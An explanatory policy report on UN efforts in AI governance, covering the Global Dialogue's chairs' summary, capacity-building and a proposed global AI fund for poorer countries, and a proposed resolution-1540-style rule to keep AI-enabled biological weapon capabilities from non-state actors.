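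A chairs' summary has much less authority than a negotiated text. Diplomats bargain over a negotiated text, much as they do over the IPCC's summaries, until nobody objects or a majority is ready to vote for it. The two ambassadors in Geneva only had to summarize what they heard, without getting countries to agree on the wording.

| | Co-Chairs' summary | Negotiated text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the wording | The two Co-Chairs | The governments |
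| What happens to disagreements | The Co-Chairs can describe them | Negotiators often remove them or use vague wording |
| Time taken | Two months after the Geneva meeting | Eleven months for resolution 79/325 |
| What a government can say later | That it never agreed | That it didn't mean what others think |

The summary can therefore report disputes more openly. López and Tammsaar wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Those differences cover almost everything a treaty would have to settle. But when the summary reports convergence, that is only the Co-Chairs' judgment, and no government has committed itself to anything.

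### What talking can achieve

The Dialogue's surest benefit is that governments learn which problems others care about and where a compromise might be possible. A ministry with two AI officials can find out in two days what other countries have tried. Even the US government accepts this use of the UN, since Kratsios told the Security Council that international bodies should share good practice.

A second benefit is that the UN gives a voice to countries that smaller forums leave out. Several participants in the Brookings discussion saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. Speeches give a country little influence unless somebody later changes a plan because of them. The summary's emphasis on capacity is a modest sign that the Co-Chairs listened.

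Talk can also establish norms, or shared expectations about how governments and companies should behave. Child safety is the best candidate. In June the G7 leaders called for safety by design and for AI systems suited to a child's age. Guterres proposed his pledge in July, and the Co-Chairs gave the subject a prominent place in September. When several forums adopt the same expectation, governments and companies find it more embarrassing to ignore. But child safety is an easy case because nobody opposes protecting children, and governments will find it harder to agree on specifics, such as what a chatbot must refuse to discuss with a fifteen-year-old.

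### The lowest common denominator

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's main strength, including everyone, gives the process legitimacy but also makes agreement harder, which leads to lowest-common-denominator results.

Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 99% chance of accepting a sentence, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 81% for 21 governments and 14% for 193.

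Real governments negotiate in groups and often follow a larger ally instead of deciding independently. The true odds are therefore better than 14% for a sentence that the main groups support, but much worse for one that a great power opposes, since its allies may object as well.

No country can block a chairs' summary, and a vote needs only a majority. The General Assembly appointed the Panel by majority vote despite US opposition. But outvoting the United States on a rule for frontier models would achieve little if American companies did not have to follow it.

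Another concern, raised by the Stimson Center, a US think tank, is that AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus. This is a strong objection to asking the Dialogue for detailed technical rules, which could be out of date by the time they are adopted. It is a weaker objection to agreements on matters that change more slowly, such as which public services need human oversight.

### Can governments simply go elsewhere?

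In the summer of 2026, the United States and China both engaged in venue-shopping, or taking an issue to the friendliest forum. In late June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in Washington favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Governments met in Geneva in early July, and by 20 July China had its 29 signatories in Shanghai.

The Dialogue did nothing to prevent this, and it may have added to the confusion. The UN held two other large digital meetings in Geneva that week and launched a commission that brings together heads of government and the heads of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon, so a small delegation couldn't follow everything.

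Still, abolishing the Dialogue would not reduce venue-shopping. The American and Chinese groups would remain, and many countries that belong to neither would lose the only AI meeting where they can question both. Some participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two groups would make AI governance look like a contest between two sides. The attendance in Geneva is evidence against that picture, since far more countries came than had signed either text. One participant thought the UN's most realistic role was to coordinate existing efforts instead of creating new ones.

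### Preparations for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reports that on 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed ambassadors Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis as Co-Chairs. The pairing suits the Dialogue's purpose because South Korea wants to become one of the top three AI powers, while Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the UN's smallest members and will mostly use systems from abroad.

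Cha and Williams have a harder job than their predecessors, because they must also seek the "common understandings" that resolution 79/325 calls for. The result will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. Brookings places the review in May, at the same time as the Dialogue, but the Center on International Cooperation gives September 2027, which fits the Assembly's own timetable.

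The Co-Chairs had only about six and a half months between their appointment and the meeting. New York may be the last session, because the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more and a thin result would make an extension harder to justify.

AI incidents are the most promising subject for a common understanding. Altman asked the Security Council for faster reporting, and Bengio wanted a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Fu called for emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to The Indian Express. The US and Chinese governments have also discussed notifying each other of serious incidents. Agreeing on a definition of a serious AI incident would not require a new regulator or a ruling on whose technology to buy, so it could fit both the American and Chinese visions.

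Even this could fail, because US officials might see a common definition as the first step towards the global regulation they reject, and other governments might not want to reveal failures in their own systems. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that American involvement would improve any forum's chances. The first thing to watch in early 2027 is therefore whether the US sends people with authority to negotiate to the consultations, or only sends somebody to read a statement in May.

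## Can the UN help countries that do not build AI to use it well?

Most UN members will mainly use AI built elsewhere. A health ministry in such a country can open a chatbot account in minutes, but for patients to benefit, its clinics need electricity and an internet connection, and the system has to work in the patients' language. Nurses must also know when not to trust it, and someone must be able to test it and decide against using it.

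### What stands between access and benefit

About 65% of people in the least developed countries, the UN's list of the poorest and most vulnerable economies, are offline, according to UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), as reported in WAM's *Global AI market to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033* (2026). The share who cannot benefit from AI is slightly lower, since a nurse with an internet connection can use it for patients who have none.

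Computing power is scarcer still, and most of it is in the United States and China. A country can rent computers abroad, but it needs some of its own if it wants to store medical records within its borders or keep its systems running when a foreign supplier withdraws. According to UNCTAD, the realistic starting point for most developing countries is to adapt existing or open-source models, which takes far less computing power than building new ones.

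Many systems also work badly in local languages. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) reports a Gates Foundation finding that leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. A doctor could not use medical notes with that many mistakes. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, as the Scientific Panel noted in its United Nations report. The Panel cited an estimate that over 1,000 languages now have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems, so the main need for those languages is probably money and organisation.

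Figures on skills are less complete. The Panel reported that about a third of teachers used AI in 2024, and that those who didn't most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. AI use is probably lower in schools without internet access.

The last barrier is a shortage of institutions that can test AI systems and reject unsuitable ones. The closest available measure is the share of least developed countries with a national AI strategy, which UNCTAD puts at 12%. Having a strategy does not mean a country has such institutions, though, and many countries with one lack a plan for carrying it out.

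The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. But a health ministry has an easier task, because it only has to test one product for one use. It could collect 500 real questions from patients in the local language, ask nurses to grade the product's answers, and refuse to buy it if too many are dangerously wrong. This requires a few trained people and a contract that lets the ministry withdraw.

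These barriers compound. Suppose a clinic needs all five conditions, and 80% of clinics meet each one, independently of the others. Only 33% of clinics would then meet all five. The real share would be higher, because clinics that meet one condition tend to meet others, but training nurses still achieves little in a clinic with no connection.

### Assessments, training and standards

UNESCO's main tool is its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire on a country's laws, society, education, economy and infrastructure. UNESCO and the government consult people across the country, then publish a report on the gaps. UNESCO has used it in dozens of countries. In India the consultations involved more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

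Finding out what changed after an assessment is much harder. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that Cambodia is working on legislation that covers personal data, but that work was already under way when the assessors described it, so it can't count as a result of the assessment.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) completed 26 AI Landscape Assessments between 2024 and 2026 and had 10 more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). Governments ask for these assessments, which suggests that officials find them useful but does not show that citizens benefit.

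ITU focuses on training and technical standards. Its AI Skills Coalition offers courses from 50 partners, including governments, universities and companies. Standards can help a country that buys AI, because a shared data format makes it easier to change suppliers, but the buyer has to know enough to ask for the standard in the contract.

ITU also has a readiness framework, built from real AI projects and now in its second edition, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* (2026). Three parts of the UN therefore offer to measure much the same thing, and a ministry with two AI officials could spend months answering similar questions. The agencies can share methods, as UNDP did in November 2025 when it built on UNESCO's work for its *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). They could also accept one another's results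 in every country with almost no extra work.

Evidence on training is also weak outside the UN. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres praised a German course for policymakers. Over 87% of its graduates had reportedly implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But one official can't implement a national strategy alone, and Guterres didn't compare these graduates' countries with countries that sent nobody. The figure may only show that governments already writing a strategy sent people on the course.

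### El Salvador: from assessment to roadmap

El Salvador has gone further than most countries with UNESCO's assessment method. UNESCO worked with the country's National Artificial Intelligence Agency on the assessment and involved other government bodies, international organisations, universities and companies. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, the report described the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws as strong, and a roadmap for ethical AI followed.

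The agency helped with the assessment, which included the laws among its findings. The assessment and the laws already existed, so the roadmap is the only visible product. No public evidence shows that the roadmap has changed which systems ministries buy, how they test them, or how well public services work.

Schools would be a good place to look for such evidence. In December 2025 the AI company xAI announced that it would bring its Grok chatbot to more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools over two years. In the Turkish experiment that the Scientific Panel cited, an ordinary chatbot lowered students' later test scores. UNESCO's work would make a real difference if it led the education ministry to try Grok in some schools first, compare the students' test results and keep the right to stop, but it would achieve little if it produced a roadmap that left the rollout unchanged.

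Lesotho is trying a more practical approach as the first country to use the Blueprint for National AI Strategies, an interactive tool that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies launched in New York in September 2026. The tool guides a government from its first decision to an adopted strategy with a budget. According to the office, Lesotho's work begins with how to get computing power despite limited energy and water.

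This is a better start than a general questionnaire, because the government has to make that decision anyway. Useful advice might even be to rent computers abroad instead of building a data centre. It is too early for evidence of results.

### The network of AI centres

The UN-supported capacity network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue. It has nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). Institutions from countries including Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya and Viet Nam signed its cooperation framework.

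The UN would match what some members can offer with what others need. For example, a university with spare computing time could lend it to a centre that has collected local crop data but can't process it. This role suits the UN because it requires contacts and organisation more than money. It works only if members offer what others want and keep doing so when they are busy.

Mehdi Snene, who works on the programme in the UN's digital office, said the network must "generate measurable projects and impact", not just exist for networking (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact*, 2026). The network's main public products so far are its cooperation framework, operating rules and proposals for priority projects. By early December it had been open for only five months, so the lack of results isn't yet a failure.

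### How Guterres wants to pay for a global fund

In July 2025 Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries move from what he called "AI nascent" to "AI experimenters". A nascent country has unreliable internet and electricity, very few experts and usually no AI strategy. An experimenter has basic computing power, pilot projects in areas such as health and farming, and a small but growing number of professionals.

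He gave governments several ways to raise the money, and each has a weakness:

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Governments and foundations pay into a shared fund | Aid budgets are shrinking |
| Share of technology sales | Large platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions | Companies can refuse |
| Digital assets | Cryptocurrency exchanges donate a little from each trade | Income would rise and fall with the market |
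| Loans alongside grants | Development banks add their own money | Countries have to repay it |
| AI development bonds | Investors pay now, and donors repay them over many years | Donors must first make binding pledges |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt if a country spends the same amount on AI | The money might have gone to schools or clinics |
| Blended finance | Grants reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies | The poorest countries have few profitable AI companies |

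Even at the highest rate, the share of technology sales would raise $3 billion only after $6 trillion in transactions. Guterres compared it with the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health body. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, which is less than he wants for AI within four years. Governments such as France made the airline charge compulsory, while technology companies would be making a donation.

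The bonds are modelled on a scheme that nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines, in its first five years. But that scheme relied on legally binding pledges that donors had already made, lasting 10 to 20 years. Bonds let a fund spend donors' money sooner but don't bring in new donors. They are also a poor way to pay for AI chips, which would be obsolete long before the donors had finished paying.

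Guterres proposed copying parts of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. The fund releases money as countries meet agreed targets, and independent experts review their plans. Targets would be harder to choose for AI. A health programme can count the people treated, but counting published AI strategies or installed computers would not show whether any service had improved.

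### No known pledges

In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, the top of his range. He told the AI summit in New Delhi that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India. He also asked technology tycoons to contribute, according to AFP's *AI cannot be left to 'whims of a few billionaires'* (2026).

In July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. The Bridgetown summit in November urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. No pledge to the fund was publicly known by early December.

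The UN's progress tracker marks the milestone for this work as "completed" because the milestone was to submit the 2025 report (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). Targets like this make capacity-building look more successful than it is.

Part of the problem is that Guterres is asking for money while official aid is falling sharply, as Franczak and Abrar describe in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (2026). Donors also have reasons to keep control of their money, since a government that funds its own programme can choose which countries to help and take the credit. They would also be pledging to a fund that doesn't exist yet.

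### What $3 billion could buy

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI, Tom's Hardware reported. The full $3 billion would be about 0.4% of that.

With a $3 billion fund, the UN can't help poor countries catch up with the leading developers, because one of the largest AI data centres costs tens of billions of dollars. The fund couldn't get everyone online either. Roughly 750 million people in the least developed countries are offline, so it would come to about $4 for each of them.

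But most of these countries want to use AI, which costs much less than building frontier models. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund split $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million, or about $11 million if the fund had only $1 billion.

Over four years, a country might spend $33 million like this (the prices are only illustrative):

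- $10 million on a small computing centre and its electricity
- $8 million on renting computers abroad
- $6 million on 30 engineers and testers, at $50,000 a year each
- $5 million on recordings and texts in local languages
- $4 million on training teachers, health workers and officials

This could help a small country with few AI experts a lot, but it would provide little per person in Ethiopia, which has well over 100 million people. A fund covering fewer countries could give each one more, but governments would then argue about which to leave out.

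The harder problem comes in the fifth year, when the engineers still need salaries and the computers need replacing. Guterres proposed a temporary fund with an exit strategy. A white paper by the Emirates Foundation and its partners found that institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years, according to Khaleej Times. Unless a government includes the staff in its own budget, much of the new capacity could be lost when the grant ends.

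### Who else offers help

The Gates Foundation has already committed $1 billion over two years, which equals the low end of Guterres's range. About $400 million is for education, $400 million for health, $100 million for farming and $100 million for data in neglected languages, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian article drawing on the Associated Press. The foundation and OpenAI have also committed $50 million to train health workers in Rwandan clinics.

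A foundation can act quickly because it doesn't need 193 governments to agree. It also chooses its own priorities, and none of those four categories is for regulators who might reject a product.

| Who | What they offer | Main drawback for the country |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Models, computing credits and training | They want customers, and can raise prices or withdraw a product |
| Foundations | Fast grants and experience in health or education | They set the priorities and may leave after a few years |
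| Development banks | Large sums and experience with infrastructure | Loans suit projects that earn money |
| The United States and China | Technology, finance and political support | The country may come to depend on one supplier |
| The UN | Advice, training and staff in many poor countries | It has little money and few computers to offer |

Development banks are best placed to pay for electricity and internet connections, which AI needs but also have many other uses. Guterres suggested that they could help run the global fund, which would make sense because they have more experience than the UN with large technology projects. Banks are less useful for testing a medical chatbot, because it earns no money even when it saves lives.

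The UN also has competition in policy advice. The OECD is piloting a toolkit that uses a questionnaire to identify a government's priorities and AI to find relevant policies from other countries, according to its *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. A small ministry might reasonably use the toolkit instead of the UN's assessments.

The UN's clearest advantage is reaching countries that others miss. An African summit in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund. Guterres pointed out that even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. He also warned that many such announcements do not say where the money will come from.

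### Does the UN's neutrality help?

Guterres called the UN system an "impartial globally inclusive platform" for this work. The UN has no chips or models to sell, so its advisers can tell a government that an American package is too expensive, that a Chinese model works badly in its language, or that it should buy nothing this year, which a supplier is unlikely to say.

The UN's independence in practice is less certain. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, says it led the planning of the capacity network's interim secretariat and the drafting of its rules. The Shanghai government strongly supported the centre's creation. Institutions from Senegal, India and other countries also helped develop the network, so China doesn't control it. But American officials who distrust UN work on AI will probably notice the centre's role.

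A Microsoft manager moderated the launch of Lesotho's project, and an executive from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was on the panel. Both companies could gain if Lesotho decides to buy computing power. Their presence doesn't prove the advice will be biased, and they know more about data centres than most diplomats. The UN could protect its reputation by publishing who paid for each country's strategy, who helped write it and what they sell.

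Critics reply that neutrality matters little without money and hardware. They are right about computing power, because impartial advice is no substitute for it. Xinhua reported that participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Governments, businesses and foundations would have to pay for them. The UN could still help neighbouring countries agree on who uses the chips and when, since they might not trust one country among them to decide.

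The critics are wrong about testing, which is fairly cheap. At the illustrative salaries above, a team of 30 would cost $1.5 million a year, and even if it cost several times that, a whole region could share it. One careful test of a medical chatbot in Hausa would help both Nigeria and Niger, and neither would have to rely on the developer's results. Companies have little reason to pay for independent tests that their products might fail, and foundations that work closely with those companies may hesitate too. Centres in the UN's network could do the work if governments gave them a steady budget and agreed to publish the results, including the bad ones.

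## Can states keep dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors?

Independent tests can show whether a medical chatbot is safe for patients. They can also show whether an AI model would help somebody make a weapon, and governments that disagree about almost everything else in AI have a common reason to want to know. The case for acting on this shared interest has four steps:

1. Rival governments all fear attacks by terrorists and criminals.
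2. AI may give these groups uplift, which means it makes them more able to do harm than other available help would.
3. One careless state could let such a group get a dangerous capability and use it anywhere.
4. A common rule against this would therefore make every state safer, including states that distrust each other.

The argument doesn't depend on trust or shared values, so it is well suited to the UN. But it fails if any of its steps fails.

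### Do rival governments fear the same attackers?

On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the 2001 attacks on the United States, the Security Council unanimously called for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of new technologies, including AI. The US ambassador said condemning terrorism was one of the few things the Council's members do together, according to The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists*. In August, a Chinese diplomat had warned the Council that terrorists were using AI for propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and attacks, Dainik Hawk's *चीन का उभरती तकनीकों के दुरुपयोग पर रोक लगाने का आह्वान* reported. In November, India's ambassador called the possible misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

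Governments agree much less about who the terrorists are. UN members have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the talks before the September statement were tense, partly because of references to specific groups. China's warning covered separatism and religious extremism as well as violent terrorism, so a government could use a rule on "terrorist AI" against peaceful opponents.

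A rule can avoid this dispute by banning a weapon instead of particular groups. A ban on biological weapons, for example, would apply to anyone who tried to make one, whatever their cause.

Another reason to focus on weapons is that governments would find it easier to agree on limits for them than for online speech. Few governments would want a private group to have a weapon that could start a pandemic. Radicalisation is already a problem. In February 2026 the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief, Alexandre Zouev, told the Council that AI was increasingly fuelling radicalisation and recruitment, especially of young people (United Nations, *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*, 2026). But governments disagree about what people may say online, so they would struggle to agree on a limit.

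### How much does AI help someone make a weapon?

A model can answer many questions about dangerous biology without adding much to what a determined person could do with textbooks and the internet. To measure how much it adds, researchers therefore have to compare people who use AI with people who don't.

Tests of knowledge alone give the most alarming results. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

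Tests of planning measure uplift more directly. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet, though someone with a good plan would still be far from having a working weapon.

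The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 novices either internet access alone or internet access plus leading AI models from mid-2025. They all attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

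Those percentages represent about four and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but chance could explain even that. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

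This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. By a standard approximation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the change about 70% of the time. A trial would have needed roughly 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Developers have since become more worried about their newer models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", according to the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

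Anthropic's judgment and the trial's findings can both be right, because they concern models released about a year apart, and a group with money and trained scientists can use advice that a novice can't. But Anthropic sells the model it judged, so independent researchers should check its conclusion. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why practical skill matters. It had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It then made a nerve agent and used it to kill 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI model that could diagnose failed experiments might remove some of the obstacles that defeated the cult's biologists, but it could not supply equipment or materials.

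The evidence that AI helps criminals is stronger for computer crime. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding tool in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. Such an attack needs no laboratory, and the criminal can try again within minutes if it fails.

So the second step of the argument is well supported for computer crime. It is plausible for biological weapons, but the size of the effect is unknown. This evidence justifies cheap precautions against a pandemic but is a poor basis for stopping all work on advanced models.

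### Can one careless state endanger everyone?

The example of twenty states showed how much one weak state can matter, but which state is weak depends on what governments are trying to control.

For closed frontier models, the states that can keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors are probably the few with a leading AI company. The United States, China and a few others could reduce the risk of misuse by non-state actors without waiting for the rest of the UN.

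For controls on biological materials, by contrast, the UN's universal membership is an advantage. Laboratories around the world order custom-made DNA by post. If one country's suppliers don't check what they are making or who is buying it, customers whom careful suppliers would refuse can order from them instead. Nearly every country also has to control dangerous samples in its own laboratories.

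### Would a common rule serve every state?

Even if all governments want to prevent the same disaster, some may not want to accept the burden of the rule that would prevent it. A government with a large AI industry may worry that strict controls will help its rivals, while a poor government may have more urgent uses for its few biologists and inspectors.

Biological weapons are the most promising subject for a rule because most states have already renounced them. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing or possessing them and has more than 180 member states. A rule to keep these weapons from private groups would therefore not require those governments to give up anything they can lawfully keep.

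Cyberattacks are a harder subject because governments want the same tools for spying and defence, and some tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. Governments could still share warnings about software flaws, but they are unlikely to accept a rule that keeps the best hacking tools from everyone.

### What Security Council resolution 1540 requires

The closest precedent is resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. Investigators had recently exposed a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan, for which a factory in Malaysia had made parts bound for Libya's nuclear programme. The case showed that private suppliers in countries without nuclear weapons could help spread them.

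Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution bound every UN member at once. Each state must:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire, transport or use these weapons, or to help others do so
- secure related materials and control their movement across borders, including exports.

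The resolution covers anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority, so governments don't have to agree on a list of terrorists. Each state writes its own laws, and no international police force enforces them.

A committee of the Council's 15 members tracks what states do. Governments send it reports, and a group of experts helps it record their laws in a long checklist called a matrix. The committee also passes requests for help to governments and organisations that can provide it. It relies mainly on what states report about themselves, because it is not an inspectorate.

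### Has resolution 1540 worked?

The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* reports that by August 2025, 21 years after the Council adopted Resolution 1540, 185 member states had submitted at least a first report and eight had not. Only 48 had produced voluntary national action plans, and 24 had made 33 requests for help between them. The committee's chair called full implementation "a long-term task".

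The first number shows that almost every government accepted the duty to report, but not that border guards could recognise a dangerous shipment or that a court would punish the smuggler. Malaysia's broad 2010 law on exports of sensitive goods is better evidence. Resolution 1540 probably contributed to that law, but so did the Khan scandal and pressure from the United States.

The committee's work has suffered from disputes among its members. It had failed to agree on a programme of work for 2025, and governments complained about vacant posts in the group of experts. The US representative said Russia had kept experts away from events, particularly those sponsored by Western countries or about sensitive topics such as making synthetic pathogens. Russia replied that the committee must stay within its mandate and objected to "artificially introducing" subjects such as digital development.

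The simplest reform would be to add questions about AI to the matrix. South Korea's representative asked whether the matrix, last revised in 2017, was still suitable given changes in science. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council in March 2026 that people could misuse AI, gene editing and synthetic biology to spread such weapons, according to People's Daily Online's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). But the committee works by consensus, so Russia could block even new questions.

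### Was the Council acting as a legislator?

The Security Council usually responds to a particular crisis, such as an invasion, but in resolution 1540 it set general rules for all states, with no end date. India and other governments objected in 2004 that the Council was acting as a legislature without authority from other states to make laws for them. Pakistan doubted that a body whose five permanent members all had nuclear weapons was the right one to oversee control of those weapons, though it voted for the final text.

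The main advantage of a Security Council resolution over a treaty is speed. Resolution 1540 covered all states on the day it passed. The treaty against nuclear terrorism that the General Assembly adopted in 2005 binds only the states that join it, and roughly two-thirds have done so in more than twenty years. That difference matters a great deal because non-state actors can exploit whichever state has the weakest controls.

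The objection would be stronger for AI. Most uses of AI are peaceful, and the two leading AI powers both have a veto, so other states could reasonably distrust a rule that protected those countries' lead. The Council could reduce this problem by publishing a draft, hearing from states not on the Council, and setting a date when the rule would lapse unless the Council renewed it.

France has offered a legal argument for Security Council action. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France said at the September 2026 meeting that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cyber, biological and chemical fields. On that view, AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The argument is convincing for biological weapons, which the Council called a threat to peace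 in 2004.

### What an AI version would have to specify

An AI version of resolution 1540 would first have to define the dangerous capability. Computing power would be a poor measure, because a small specialised model could be more dangerous than a large general one. A better definition would cover any model that, without safeguards, gives non-state actors substantially more help than the internet and older software do in making a biological or chemical weapon able to kill large numbers of people.

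Applying that definition would be difficult. A laboratory trial takes months and may be too small to detect an important effect, so governments would also need faster tests, such as expert reviews of a model's advice. They should publish the general definition but keep the detailed questions secret, since a full list could guide an attacker. The network of government AI institutes could develop the tests, but China would need to trust the results.

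The rule would then need controls at three points:

| Control | Who would apply it | Which countries matter first | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model security | Developers with a dangerous model | The few countries where those developers work | Models that developers publish openly |
| Access screening | Companies that offer the model online | Countries where those companies operate | People who run a downloaded model themselves |
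| Checks on DNA orders | Companies that make synthetic DNA | Every country with a supplier | Suppliers outside the scheme |

Model security means protecting a model's trained parameters from theft, including by employees. Access screening means blocking dangerous requests from the public while letting identified scientists do legitimate work, since a vaccine researcher may need information that a company would refuse to give an anonymous user.

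To screen an order, a DNA supplier compares it with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Several large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Screening takes time and money, so companies that screen can lose business to those that don't. A universal rule would remove that disadvantage. Suppliers also need to update their software. Microsoft scientists reported in 2025 that AI could redesign some dangerous proteins so that screening tools missed them, and that a software update fixed most but not all of the problem.

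Governments would also have to decide who reports to whom. Companies could report serious incidents and test results to their national authority, which would send the UN a summary without trade secrets or dangerous details. Every state would report on its laws, but only countries with the relevant companies would have to report on model security or DNA suppliers. The 1540 committee could receive the reports if its members agreed; otherwise, the Security Council would need a new committee.

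Some states would need help to comply. Resolution 1540 only invites states to help others if they can. A stronger version would name a coordinator and set aside money. A useful aid package would include a model law, free screening software and a contact for urgent questions. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation, already offers free software for checking DNA orders, so the UN would not have to build its own.

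All these rules would quickly become outdated. A yearly technical review could update the tests without changing the basic duty not to help private groups make such weapons.

### What Amodei asked the Council to do

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made three suggestions to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes them:

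- narrow agreements that all countries can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models and check one another's commitments
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system), with a system for notifying countries of AI incidents that affect global security.

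*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted to start with the narrow agreements. This is sensible, but a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would add little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons by any means, and Security Council resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw private attempts to make them.

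According to Zee News, Amodei's ban would also prohibit allowing AI technologies to be used for this purpose. This provision might oblige governments to make developers test models and protect dangerous ones. Without it, states could agree to a ban that changed no company's behaviour.

Anthropic's CEO had proposed a national version in June 2026. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that he called for mandatory third-party tests, including tests of whether models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for governments to have the power to block models that presented unacceptable risks. An international agreement could require each government to have this power but let each decide when to use it.

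### How governments have responded

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, came closest to Amodei's suggestions on testing. In his *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), he called for rigorous tests of frontier models, more government access to information about what companies are doing, and stronger defences in case someone misused a model that had passed its tests. France's foreign minister asked states to write rules together within the UN.

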